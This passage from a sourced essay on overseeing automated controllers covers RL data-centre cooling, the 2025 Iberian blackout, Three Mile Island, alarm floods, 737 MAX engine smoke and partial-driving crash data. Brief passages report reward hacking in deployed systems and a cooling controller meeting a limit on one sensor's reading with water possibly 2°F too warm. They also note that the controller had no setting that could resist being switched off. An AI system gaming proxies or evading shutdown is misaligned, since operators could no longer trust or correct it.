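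Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as live experiments, not a lasting rollout, and does not count the data centres as a confirmed case without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues are Google engineers, so their description is fairly good evidence that the data centres should count, though it doesn't show how widely Google uses the system.

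Other operators report similar savings. Meta has used AI to adjust the airflow in its data centres since 2021, and its paper *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20 per cent less fan energy and 4 per cent less water in one pilot region. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports a cut in energy use of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre. But *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) reports that most data centres still used conventional controllers tuned by hand. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (September 2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms.

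The Japanese automation company Yokogawa reported running a learned controller at a chemical plant for 35 days (Yokogawa, 2022). A later trial, on a distillation column, lasted almost a year. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, then adopted the controller permanently, which Yokogawa (2023) called a world first. The controller remains in routine use, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Such plants are still unusual. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that people still typically run or supervise chemical processes, and that many quality and safety limits in these processes allow no violations.

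Factory robots show a similar gap between research and use. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) rated 324 learned models for robot control against 149 criteria for industrial use, and the best met only a fraction of them. The survey includes models that were not trained on a reward.

None of this evidence bears directly on insulin pumps or power grids. All the insulin results above come from simulated patients. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) suggests fully automated AI for balancing grid loads within milliseconds, where people are too slow to act, but this is a recommendation, not a report of a learned controller in use.

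The field accounts of cooling and chemical plants describe no case of reward hacking. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the accounts cover few sites and most come from companies that built or sold the systems. Liu and colleagues call reward hacking "alarmingly common" in real deployments. Pan and colleagues give the real example of YouTube's recommendation system, where optimising for watch time harmed user satisfaction. This shows that proxies fail outside simulators, but a recommendation system doesn't run a machine that an operator supervises.

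### Fixed limits

The cooling controller's reward was the negative of the energy used. On its own, this is a terrible objective, because a cooling plant uses the least energy when it is off. Luo and colleagues had to meet all the needs of the occupants and equipment through limits they placed around the learned part of the controller.

Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It kept only combinations that satisfied 59 limits on the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and sensor readings each combination would produce. The controller discarded any that seemed likely to break one of 24 limits on those readings, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagreed. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for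 disagreement. In 5 per cent of cases, or about 14 times a day, it instead tried a promising combination whose effect was less certain, to learn from it.

The limits on settings were absolute, but keeping readings within their limits depended on accurate predictions. Early versions of the networks predicted badly in a way that ordinary accuracy tests missed. They were trained on records of the hand-written rules, which nearly always chose the same settings, so they estimated energy use from the weather and the building's demand without using the settings. The engineers found this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as an expert would expect.

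The building's management system checked each command from the learned controller and could change it. The controller could act only after an operator turned a switch, and control returned automatically to the hand-written rules if the controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted combination of settings. Staff could also disconnect it whenever they were uneasy. None of its 12 settings moved the switch, so it would have had few ways to act on any incentive to avoid being switched off.

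Standards and law favour the same arrangement. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. They also cite the EU's AI Act, which calls, where relevant, for built-in limits that the system cannot override. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Introducing a controller in stages adds further protection. *LC-Opt* (2025) describes a plan to test a cooling controller in simulation and on a small physical rig, then run it in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where it computes actions that nobody carries out. The controller would run some non-critical equipment, under supervision, only after these stages.

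Laidlaw and colleagues object that someone who can't write down a complete reward may not be able to list every limit either. The cooling trials partly support this objection. The building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that were routine under the old rules, and the engineers relaxed those limits.

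Still, a limit is easier to get right than a reward. It only has to mark a boundary, and no amount of saved energy can compensate for crossing it. The mistakes in the cooling trials were also mostly on the safe side, since a controller with no permitted action handed the plant back to the old rules. That works for a building because the old rules were already good enough, but it would be less reassuring on equipment that has no adequate older controller.

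A limit also depends on the sensor used to enforce it. At times during the trials, the chilled water had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C) according to a main sensor. A sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that the main sensor measured as 43°F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading up to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the controller's improvements, which it was if the main sensor was right. If the chiller's own sensor was right, the controller met the limit with water that was 2°F too warm. It would have chosen the same setting in both cases, because the limit applied to the main sensor's reading rather than the water's actual temperature.

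## Automatic systems that work against each other

No other controller acted on the plants while the learned cooling controllers ran them. Most automatic systems share a process with others, and an electricity grid is an extreme case because thousands of devices act on the same wires, each following its own rule. On 28 April 2025, such devices together blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal, cutting off more than 50 million people. It was Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first there caused by excessively high voltage. A panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the results in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

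### Voltage and the two kinds of power

Voltage is the electrical push that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and voltages far above this level can damage equipment.

Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does work such as turning a motor or heating an oven. Reactive power, measured in Mvar, describes energy that flows back and forth without doing any work. The current in a grid reverses direction 100 times a second. A coil, such as the winding of a motor, stores energy in a magnetic field as the current rises and returns it as the current falls. A capacitor stores energy in an electric field while the coil is returning its energy, and returns it while the coil is storing, so the two can cancel each other out.

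By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. Absorbing it lowers the voltage and producing it raises the voltage (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). Reactive power has to be absorbed close to where the voltage is high, because sending it a long way requires large voltage differences along the route.

A transmission line behaves like both a capacitor and a coil. Its capacitor effect hardly changes during the day, but its coil effect grows with the square of the current. Suppose a busy line produces 60 Mvar and absorbs 100. It absorbs a net 40 Mvar, which pulls the voltage down. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 25 Mvar, so it produces a net 35 Mvar and pushes the voltage up. Voltage therefore rises when lines carry less current, whether because a power station has stopped generating or because customers have stopped drawing power.

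### Half an hour of oscillations

The day was mild and sunny. Wind and solar plants, many of them in the south-west, produced about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity. Ten conventional power stations, fewer than usual, had the job of adjusting the voltage, and few of them were in the south-west.

At 12:03, voltage and power flows in Iberia began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes this to the automatic controls of a single renewable plant, which the investigators did not name. At 12:19 a slower swing began, of a kind familiar to engineers, in which generators in Iberia speed up and slow down against those in eastern Europe. Operators have to damp such swings quickly.

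Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, had agreed a protocol with its French counterpart for damping these swings. Its operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and switched a direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed flow. The swings died away, but reconnecting the lines and reducing exports also raised the voltage, because the extra lines spread the same current more thinly and less current crossed Spain. The operators had also disconnected some reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the swings.

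None of this took the voltage out of its permitted range. *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the panel's report, puts it below 420 kV at 12:32. The protocol had stopped the oscillations but left less room for the voltage to rise.

### Plants that did not respond to voltage

Solar and wind plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises. Portugal uses this ability in plants above 1 MW. In Spain most renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to active power:

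reactive power = active power × √(1 − power factor²) ÷ power factor

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs 0.203 Mvar for every megawatt it produces, regardless of voltage. A plant producing 500 MW therefore absorbs about 102 Mvar. If it cuts its output to 300 MW, it absorbs about 61 Mvar, or 41 Mvar less. The cut also reduces the load on the lines, so the plant absorbs less just when the grid needs it to absorb more.

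Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. If they all ran at a power factor of 0.98, that took away another 102 Mvar. Spanish rules required them to run this way. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, noted that Spain had for many years required plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used the capability.

Conventional generators were the main automatic defence. Each had to meet a reactive power target at least 75 per cent of the time, and the panel found that some did not. The rule was also a poor proxy for what the grid needed. It set no standard for how a generator should respond to a sudden change, and there was no penalty for breaking it. A generator could miss its target for 15 minutes in every hour and still comply, while the collapse took less than 90 seconds.

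The remaining way to lower the voltage was to connect more reactors. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, but operators had to switch in the rest by hand and did not have time. Bialek notes that about half the reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

### The cascade

As the voltage climbed, some small rooftop solar systems switched themselves off. Then larger plants disconnected in three groups:

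| Time | Where | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |

Spain lost 2,010 MW of generation in about 20 seconds. The first group of generators was cut off when overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) lists that trip as a loss of 355 MW of generation and 165 Mvar of reactive power absorption, four times the absorption lost in the example above. Each trip removed absorption and reduced the power flowing through the lines, which raised the voltage further and triggered protection elsewhere. Like the shutdown rule on the *Viking Sky*, each protection function was designed to protect one piece of equipment, regardless of the effect on the rest.

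Spain's voltage limits made this easier to start. The upper limit for its 400 kV grid was 435 kV, against 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a grid at its permitted maximum was at most 5 kV below the voltage at which they could disconnect. With Portugal's limit, the same generators would have had a margin of 15 or 20 kV.

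But the thin margin can't be the whole explanation, because transmission grid voltage was still below 435 kV when all three groups disconnected. Some plants had protection set to trip at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. The panel could not establish a cause for most of the third group. Owners of some plants said they had no fault recordings, according to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). There is strong evidence for the feedback loop, but only patchy evidence about why particular plants disconnected.

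### Why load shedding could not stop it

When a grid consumes more than it generates, its frequency falls below the normal 50 cycles per second. An automatic defence called load shedding then disconnects blocks of customers until supply and demand balance again. Load shedding began in Spain and Portugal at 12:33:19, as the frequency dropped, and it worked as designed.

But high voltage had caused the shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers removed motors and other equipment that absorbed reactive power and reduced the power flowing through the lines, so the voltage rose again. Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop solar panels on the same circuits, which adds to the shortage it is meant to correct.

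Bialek reports that the grid would have collapsed even if load shedding had been blocked, so it would be wrong to blame the blackout on load shedding. The panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe if Spain had had much more inertia, although a lack of it is a popular explanation for the blackout. Inertia comes from the spinning mass of conventional generators and slows changes in frequency. The simulations also showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

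The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21. The direct-current link was still on the fixed flow that the operators had chosen to damp the oscillations, and it kept exporting power from the collapsing grid until 12:33:24, which was 27 seconds after the Granada trip. Red Eléctrica maintained in a press release on its own investigation (2025) that Spain had not lost any European support because of the fixed flow.

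### What the panel recommended and what Spain has done

Most of the panel's recommendations on voltage would make existing equipment respond to voltage automatically. The panel recommended that generators control voltage wherever possible instead of keeping a fixed power factor, and that grid companies automate their reactors. It also recommended that Spain keep its grid between 380 and 420 kV, like other European countries. The panel wanted grid companies to check the protection settings of generators, new rooftop systems to stay connected through short periods of high voltage, and plants to change their output more gradually.

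The panel also recommended redesigning the emergency defences to detect fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. Load shedding could leave a circuit connected if it was supplying power to the grid. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor them.

The largest change so far is a revised rule, Operating Procedure 7.4, that lets renewable plants follow voltage instructions in real time. This service began on 17 March 2026. By the end of October, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 of the 32.5 eligible gigawatts (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). About 5 gigawatts had joined in three months, and at that pace the rest would take most of another year. Approved plants have passed the tests but are not necessarily controlling voltage at every moment. Meanwhile, Red Eléctrica has scheduled more gas-fired plants for voltage control than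 before the blackout, which consumers ultimately pay for.

On 24 November 2026 the Spanish cabinet approved minimum technical requirements for connecting to the grid, according to RTVE's *El Gobierno aprueba varias medidas para regular las comunidades energéticas* (2026). In September, the secretary of state for energy, Joan Groizard, had told a parliamentary inquiry that two tasks were still outstanding. These were setting procedures to limit how much the voltage fluctuates, even within its permitted range, and building synchronous compensators, spinning machines that steady the voltage without generating power.

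### The dispute over responsibility

The panel named no single cause and assigned no liability, and everyone involved has found support for their own position in its report. Red Eléctrica (2026) says it scheduled power stations for the day correctly and followed the rules. A study commissioned by the utilities' association blames Red Eléctrica for having too little capacity to absorb reactive power and for managing the grid poorly, according to Strategic Energy. An analyst quoted there puts the capacity available that day at 4,900 Mvar of a total 13,000 Mvar.

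Diario Córdoba's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reports that Groizard told the inquiry that the rules were clear and companies had to obey them. It wrongly adds that the European panel also held the generating companies responsible. The panel's list of causes includes the generators' performance, but also the manual reactors, the wide voltage range and the rules for renewable plants.

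Simulations show that more reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they do not establish who was responsible for the shortage. Red Eléctrica seems to have scheduled too little, and the generators seem to have delivered too little of what it did schedule. A court would have to decide how much shortfall Red Eléctrica should have planned for, given that nobody paid a penalty for falling short.

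People also disagree about why the rule for renewable plants came so late. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, says that Red Eléctrica had already identified the gap and was waiting for the regulator's approval. Groizard blamed the delay of nearly five years on opposition from companies with something to lose, though he admitted that nobody had felt much urgency because nobody imagined that poor voltage control could black out the whole country.

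The regulator, CNMC, opened its first proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026. CNMC (2026) stressed that these concerned possible rule breaches, some on days other than that of the blackout, and did not attribute the blackout to any company. In early December it was preparing to issue the first proposed fines, for minor breaches, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Sur in English's *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* reports that the oil company has sued the three utilities for €120 million and named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable.

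### Überlingen, 2002

This kind of conflict can arise between just two controllers, one of which can be a person. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was handling them alone, at two workstations, with part of his equipment out of service for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

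Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. TCAS units on nearby aircraft exchange data by radio and coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Seven seconds after the controller began his instruction, TCAS commanded the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew descended. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and they continued descending when the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

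The controller told the Tupolev to descend because he expected the Boeing to stay level. The TCAS solution required the Tupolev to climb. Either command would have worked on its own. The controller's screen did not show the TCAS commands, and TCAS had no data on his instructions.

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between the controller's instruction and the TCAS command, and their manuals were unclear about which to follow. Germany's accident investigators found the international and company rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The same conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had commanded a climb.

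In 2003 the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, made explicit that a pilot who receives a TCAS command must follow it even if a controller has ordered something different. Giving TCAS priority makes sense in those final seconds, because it coordinates both aircraft and a controller can speak to only one crew at a time. But the rule protects against conflicting instructions only if both crews obey it, and it does not give the controller and TCAS the same information. In many control centres, the controller still learns of a TCAS command only when a pilot reports it by radio.

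Spain's grid had the same two gaps in April 2025. First, its controllers had no shared estimate of the grid's state. Load shedding responded to frequency, while each plant's protection responded to the voltage at its own equipment. According to pv magazine, Red Eléctrica's operators could not see in real time how far the generators were falling short of their reactive power targets. Second, shedding load to restore the balance of power also raised the voltage, which was tripping generators, and no rule resolved this conflict.

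A ranking as simple as ICAO's would not work there. If keeping the grid running always came first, high voltage could wreck equipment needed for the recovery, but if protecting plants always came first, the cascade could happen again. A workable rule has to specify how high a voltage each plant must withstand, and for how long, before its protection may disconnect it. Spain already had part of such a rule, but some plants' protection was set to trip below the required voltage.

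## What operators and investigators can see

When Spain's grid collapsed, its operators could not see how far the generators were falling short of their reactive power targets. People who supervise a single plant, aircraft or car can be just as poorly informed, even with hundreds of indicators in front of them. Investigators also lack information, since they can reconstruct only what the equipment recorded.

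### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The plant had installed a control-room light for this valve after it stuck open a year before the accident. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean the valve had closed and did not act on other signs that it was open. A summary by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, calls the command signal "not an adequate proxy" for the valve's position.

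A light like this, which shows the command sent to the valve, is correct whenever the valve works, so operators learn to trust it. It misleads them only when the valve fails. A switch that the valve pressed as it closed would have shown whether it had closed, and comparing that switch with the command would have revealed the fault directly.

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The open valve was at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and the water level in that tank rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators worried that the whole system was filling up, and a misleading light helped persuade them to intervene. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core lost its covering of water and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that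 the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

### Alarm floods

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. According to the President's Commission, the firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

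The same problem contributed to an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Lightning had disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators spent several hours trying to keep it running. The control system indicated that a vessel's outlet valve was open when it was shut, so liquid kept flowing in but could not drain. The excess eventually filled a drum connected to the refinery's flare, and a pipe leading from the drum broke.

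In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They missed the one that warned of a high level in the drum. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which investigated, criticised the number of alarms, their poor prioritisation and the lack of a display showing an overview of the process. The explosion caused 26 minor injuries and about £48 million of damage.

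Industry bodies have since published limits on how many alarms one operator should have to handle. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that run industrial plants, and in the American standard ISA-18.2:

| Measure, for one operator | Limit |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal running | about 1 alarm every 10 minutes, and at most 2 |
| Start of an alarm flood | more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
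| Share of time spent in a flood | less than 1 per cent |

If the two operators at Milford Haven split the alarms equally, each received about 12 times the flood threshold. A limit on the weekly average would not have shown this, because an average of one alarm every ten minutes allows 1,008 a week. A plant could have 275 alarms in 11 minutes and still stay within that limit.

Many plants have not met even the average. A widely reproduced comparison from the 2000s, by the company Matrikon, found averages of five to nine alarms every ten minutes across several industries, with peaks of 180 to 350. The figures are old, and Matrikon had an interest in finding a problem because it sold alarm-management software. But the *Viking Sky*'s engineers were receiving alarms at a similar rate, roughly six every ten minutes, on the morning of the 2019 accident.

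Designers can reduce alarm floods by grouping alarms that have a common cause. When a pump stops, for example, the operator needs only the pump alarm, not separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and a falling level downstream. But if the level is falling because of a leak that happened at the same time, the grouping hides the leak.

### When the alarms stop

An alarm system can also fail without alerting its operators. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working, and the control room screens did not show the failure. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's main transmission lines disconnected after touching trees, and the operators received no alarm for any of them.

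Other grid companies telephoned to ask about problems, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and believed their grid was sound. The company's computer staff restarted the failed servers at 15:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. The operators realised at about 15:42 that the alarms were not working. Half an hour later, power cuts had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, affecting about 50 million people. Engineers later traced the alarm failure to a programming error that appeared only when two processes tried to use the same data at the same time.

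Silence from an alarm system can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the system has failed. Suppose alarms arrive at random, at the recommended average of one every ten minutes. Ten minutes of silence will then happen by chance 37 per cent of the time, but an hour of silence only about once in 400 hours, so an operator would need most of an hour to become suspicious. At six alarms every ten minutes, ten minutes of silence would be as unusual as an hour of silence at the lower rate. Reducing unnecessary alarms therefore makes this failure harder to notice. The usual remedy is for the alarm software to send a test signal every few seconds to a separate device, which sounds if the signal stops.

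### An engine device that fills the cockpit with smoke

An operator may also have working displays but not know that a piece of equipment exists or what it does, as with MCAS before the first 737 MAX crash. Another example is the load reduction device in the same aircraft's engines, although it is a mechanical safety device, not an automated control system. It works rather like a fuse.

A broken fan blade unbalances the spinning fan, which can shake the engine hard enough to damage the wing. The device responds by separating the fan from its supports. FlightGlobal reports that it also allows a lighter engine, because the structure no longer has to withstand an unbalanced fan. But when the device activates, more than a quart of oil (about a litre) can escape onto hot engine parts, and the smoke enters the aircraft's air supply. The left engine supplies air to the cockpit and the right engine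 to the cabin.

Birds triggered the device on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023. In March, near Havana, a vulture hit a right engine and smoke filled the cabin. In December, an eagle hit a left engine at about 1,000 feet after take-off from New Orleans. According to the NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026), the crew estimated that the cockpit filled with white smoke within five seconds. The captain could see nothing beyond the first officer and could barely read the instruments. The smoke cleared quickly after the first officer pulled the engine fire switch, a step on the checklist for severe engine damage. The aircraft landed safely, but the captain said the same event at night or in bad weather would have been "extremely challenging".

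Boeing's safety review board had decided that the Havana incident was not a safety concern, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*. In January 2024 Boeing told the FAA that the New Orleans incident did not meet its criteria for a safety issue either, but reversed its position three days later. It warned crews in February and later added a description of the device and new instructions to the manuals.

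Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* reports that, despite these changes, conversations with 737 pilots in 2025 suggested to the NTSB that some might still not know about the two incidents. That June, the NTSB published *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*, with five recommendations. In the urgent one, it asked the FAA to make sure that airlines told their crews about the smoke and what to do about it. In the others, it asked Boeing and the engine's maker, CFM, to finish a software change, and American and European regulators to make that change compulsory. It also asked regulators to check related engines on the Airbus A320neo and the Chinese C919. EASA has said that the device has never activated in service on the A320neo family.

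The software will detect that the device has activated and automatically close the valve that lets air from the damaged engine into the aircraft. In 2025 the companies expected to have it ready in early 2026. By April 2026 the US transport department's inspector general expected it to be finished later that year and installed across the fleet by mid-2028. Broderick reports in *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix* that the FAA plans to make the software compulsory.

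FAA staff disagreed about what pilots should do in the meantime. One group wanted them to take off with the left engine's air supply switched off so no smoke could reach the cockpit. Another group, which had the final say, thought this would add to the pilots' workload and create new risks. The disagreement was one reason for the inspector general's audit, *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*. The audit found that the FAA had followed its procedures but had not addressed every concern its own accident investigators raised.

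By January 2026 the device had not activated again, although US airlines alone were flying 612 of these aircraft in May 2025. That supports the FAA's view that the danger was not immediate, but it also means that almost no pilot will learn about the smoke from experience. Pilots could learn about it in training instead, but the inspector general found that simulators did not reproduce the device's effects properly. In a typical training session that includes smoke, the instructor just says that the cockpit is filling with smoke. In May 2026 the NTSB recommended more realistic exercises and cited lenses that fit inside a mask and reduce the wearer's vision.

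### Explaining a learned controller

Learned controllers are harder to understand because nobody wrote their rules. An operator might see that a controller has set the chilled water to 47°F but not know why. A common proposal is to display an explanation with each action, such as the sensor readings that influenced it most.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that explanations, information about how a system works and displays of its uncertainty "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight. In their framework, a person can correct an error only if the error is detectable, the person can identify it and an effective intervention is available. An explanation may help someone identify an error, but it can't give them the means to correct it.

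Experiments on whether explanations help people understand a program give mixed results. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed 124 people a learned program playing a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanation, one saw maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the program most, one saw bars showing the rewards it predicted for each option, and one saw both maps and bars. Only the group that saw both described the program's behaviour significantly better than the group that saw no explanation, but they also found the task much more demanding.

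Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI on tasks such as classifying images or making predictions. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, and explanations did not significantly change this result.

Neither result transfers directly to a cooling plant, because most participants in such experiments are new to the task, while a plant operator has years of experience with the equipment and five minutes between actions. But during an alarm flood, the operator has no time to work through a demanding explanation.

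Explanations are more likely to help engineers before a controller goes into use than to help operators during a shift. In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues had time to work out why their early networks predicted badly, and could retrain them. An operator on shift doesn't have time to diagnose a network and can't retrain it.

### What the cars recorded

After an accident, investigators depend on records that somebody chose to keep. At Three Mile Island, the reactor's manufacturer had installed a temporary data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. Regulators did not require the recorder, but it preserved much of the information investigators later used.

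Investigators also have to hear about an event. Southwest did not have to report the New Orleans incident to the NTSB, because the reporting rules cover engine debris and fire, but this engine had released oil and smoke. The agency began investigating only after the FAA told it about the incident 11 months later.

Both problems affect partial driving automation, in which a car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. In early 2024, two Fords using the company's hands-free version, BlueCruise, hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes large gaps in the data:

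| Source of data | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| BlueCruise module in the car | did not capture the crash | 2 seconds before impact |
| Driver-monitoring module in the car | 5 seconds before impact | 5 seconds before impact |
| BlueCruise data sent to Ford by radio | ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | none from that journey |

Ford suggested that the San Antonio car had lost power before the module could save its data. But the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash, so it still had some power, and the investigators never found the cause.

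In Philadelphia, another car had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments before the crash. Two seconds of data were too few to establish how that car had moved relative to the Ford, or whether it had hidden the hazard until it swerved. The Ford's forward camera saved only one image per second, at 120 by 160 pixels. The module also recorded that the software had requested a collision warning less than 0.2 seconds before impact, but not whether the car carried out the request, so nobody knows whether the driver received it. The light at Three Mile Island also showed the command but not its result.

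The investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

US law did not require Ford to record any of this. Almost all new American cars have an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking around a crash. In 2024 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, extended the required recording from 5 seconds before a crash to 20, and from two samples per second to ten. But the rule still does not require recorders to store whether an automated system was steering. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a government plan to consider adding such data.

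The NTSB first asked for this information in 2017, after investigating the first fatal crash with partial automation. In 2026 it closed its original recommendations, judging the responses unacceptable, and issued new ones. It wants recorders in new cars with partial automation to store whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received and whether any part had a fault. It also wants these cars to automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash that the manufacturer must report under NHTSA's rules.

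The European Union already requires crash recorders to store more data. According to the NTSB, they must record the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. It doesn't mention partial automation, but it covers adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, which together amount to partial automation. EU law also makes the data anonymous and restricts it to accident research, which protects drivers but makes the data less useful for determining who was responsible for a particular crash.

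### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report to NHTSA certain crashes in which partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or leave a vehicle needing a tow. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total. The next highest figure was 99, and Ford had filed 35.

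A manufacturer has to report only the crashes it learns about, so the crash reports don't show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous. Tesla found 83 per cent of its reported crashes through telematics, the data its cars send by radio. Ford's telematics do not transmit whether an airbag went off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

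The reports also give no indication of how far people drive with each system on. A made-up example shows how much these two omissions can distort the comparison:

| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting rules | 100 | 20 |
| Share the manufacturer learns about | 90% | 20% |
| Reports filed | 90 | 4 |
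| Crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 20 |

Manufacturer A files 96 per cent of the reports, but its cars crash half as often per mile.

The real figures can be partly corrected by leaving out all the reports that came from telematics, which lowers Tesla's share of the remainder to a little over half. This share still doesn't show how dangerous or safe Tesla's system is, because it isn't adjusted for mileage and Tesla would have learned of some of the omitted crashes in other ways. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, particularly since more than half of new cars from nine other large manufacturers could have partial automation by the 2023 model year. In 2017 it had asked NHTSA to collect the miles driven with these systems on, which would have supplied the denominator for a crash rate.

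NHTSA publishes most of each report, but manufacturers can ask it to withhold confidential business information. Tesla has made such requests to keep its crash descriptions and software versions out of the public database. *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the withheld details, and Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to assess how each version of its hardware and software performed.

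That is a real commercial interest, but independent safety researchers would want to make the same comparison. For example, a rise in crashes after a software update would be an important warning. NHTSA can look for one because it receives the full reports, but outside researchers have to rely on the agency to find it.

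## Why people supervising automation miss its errors

A clear display doesn't help an operator who isn't looking at it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that even conscientious people supervising automation will inevitably miss some of its errors because of the job designers leave them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. About 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper by late 2016, according to Strauch's 2017 tribute, also called *Ironies of Automation*.

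### Bainbridge's argument

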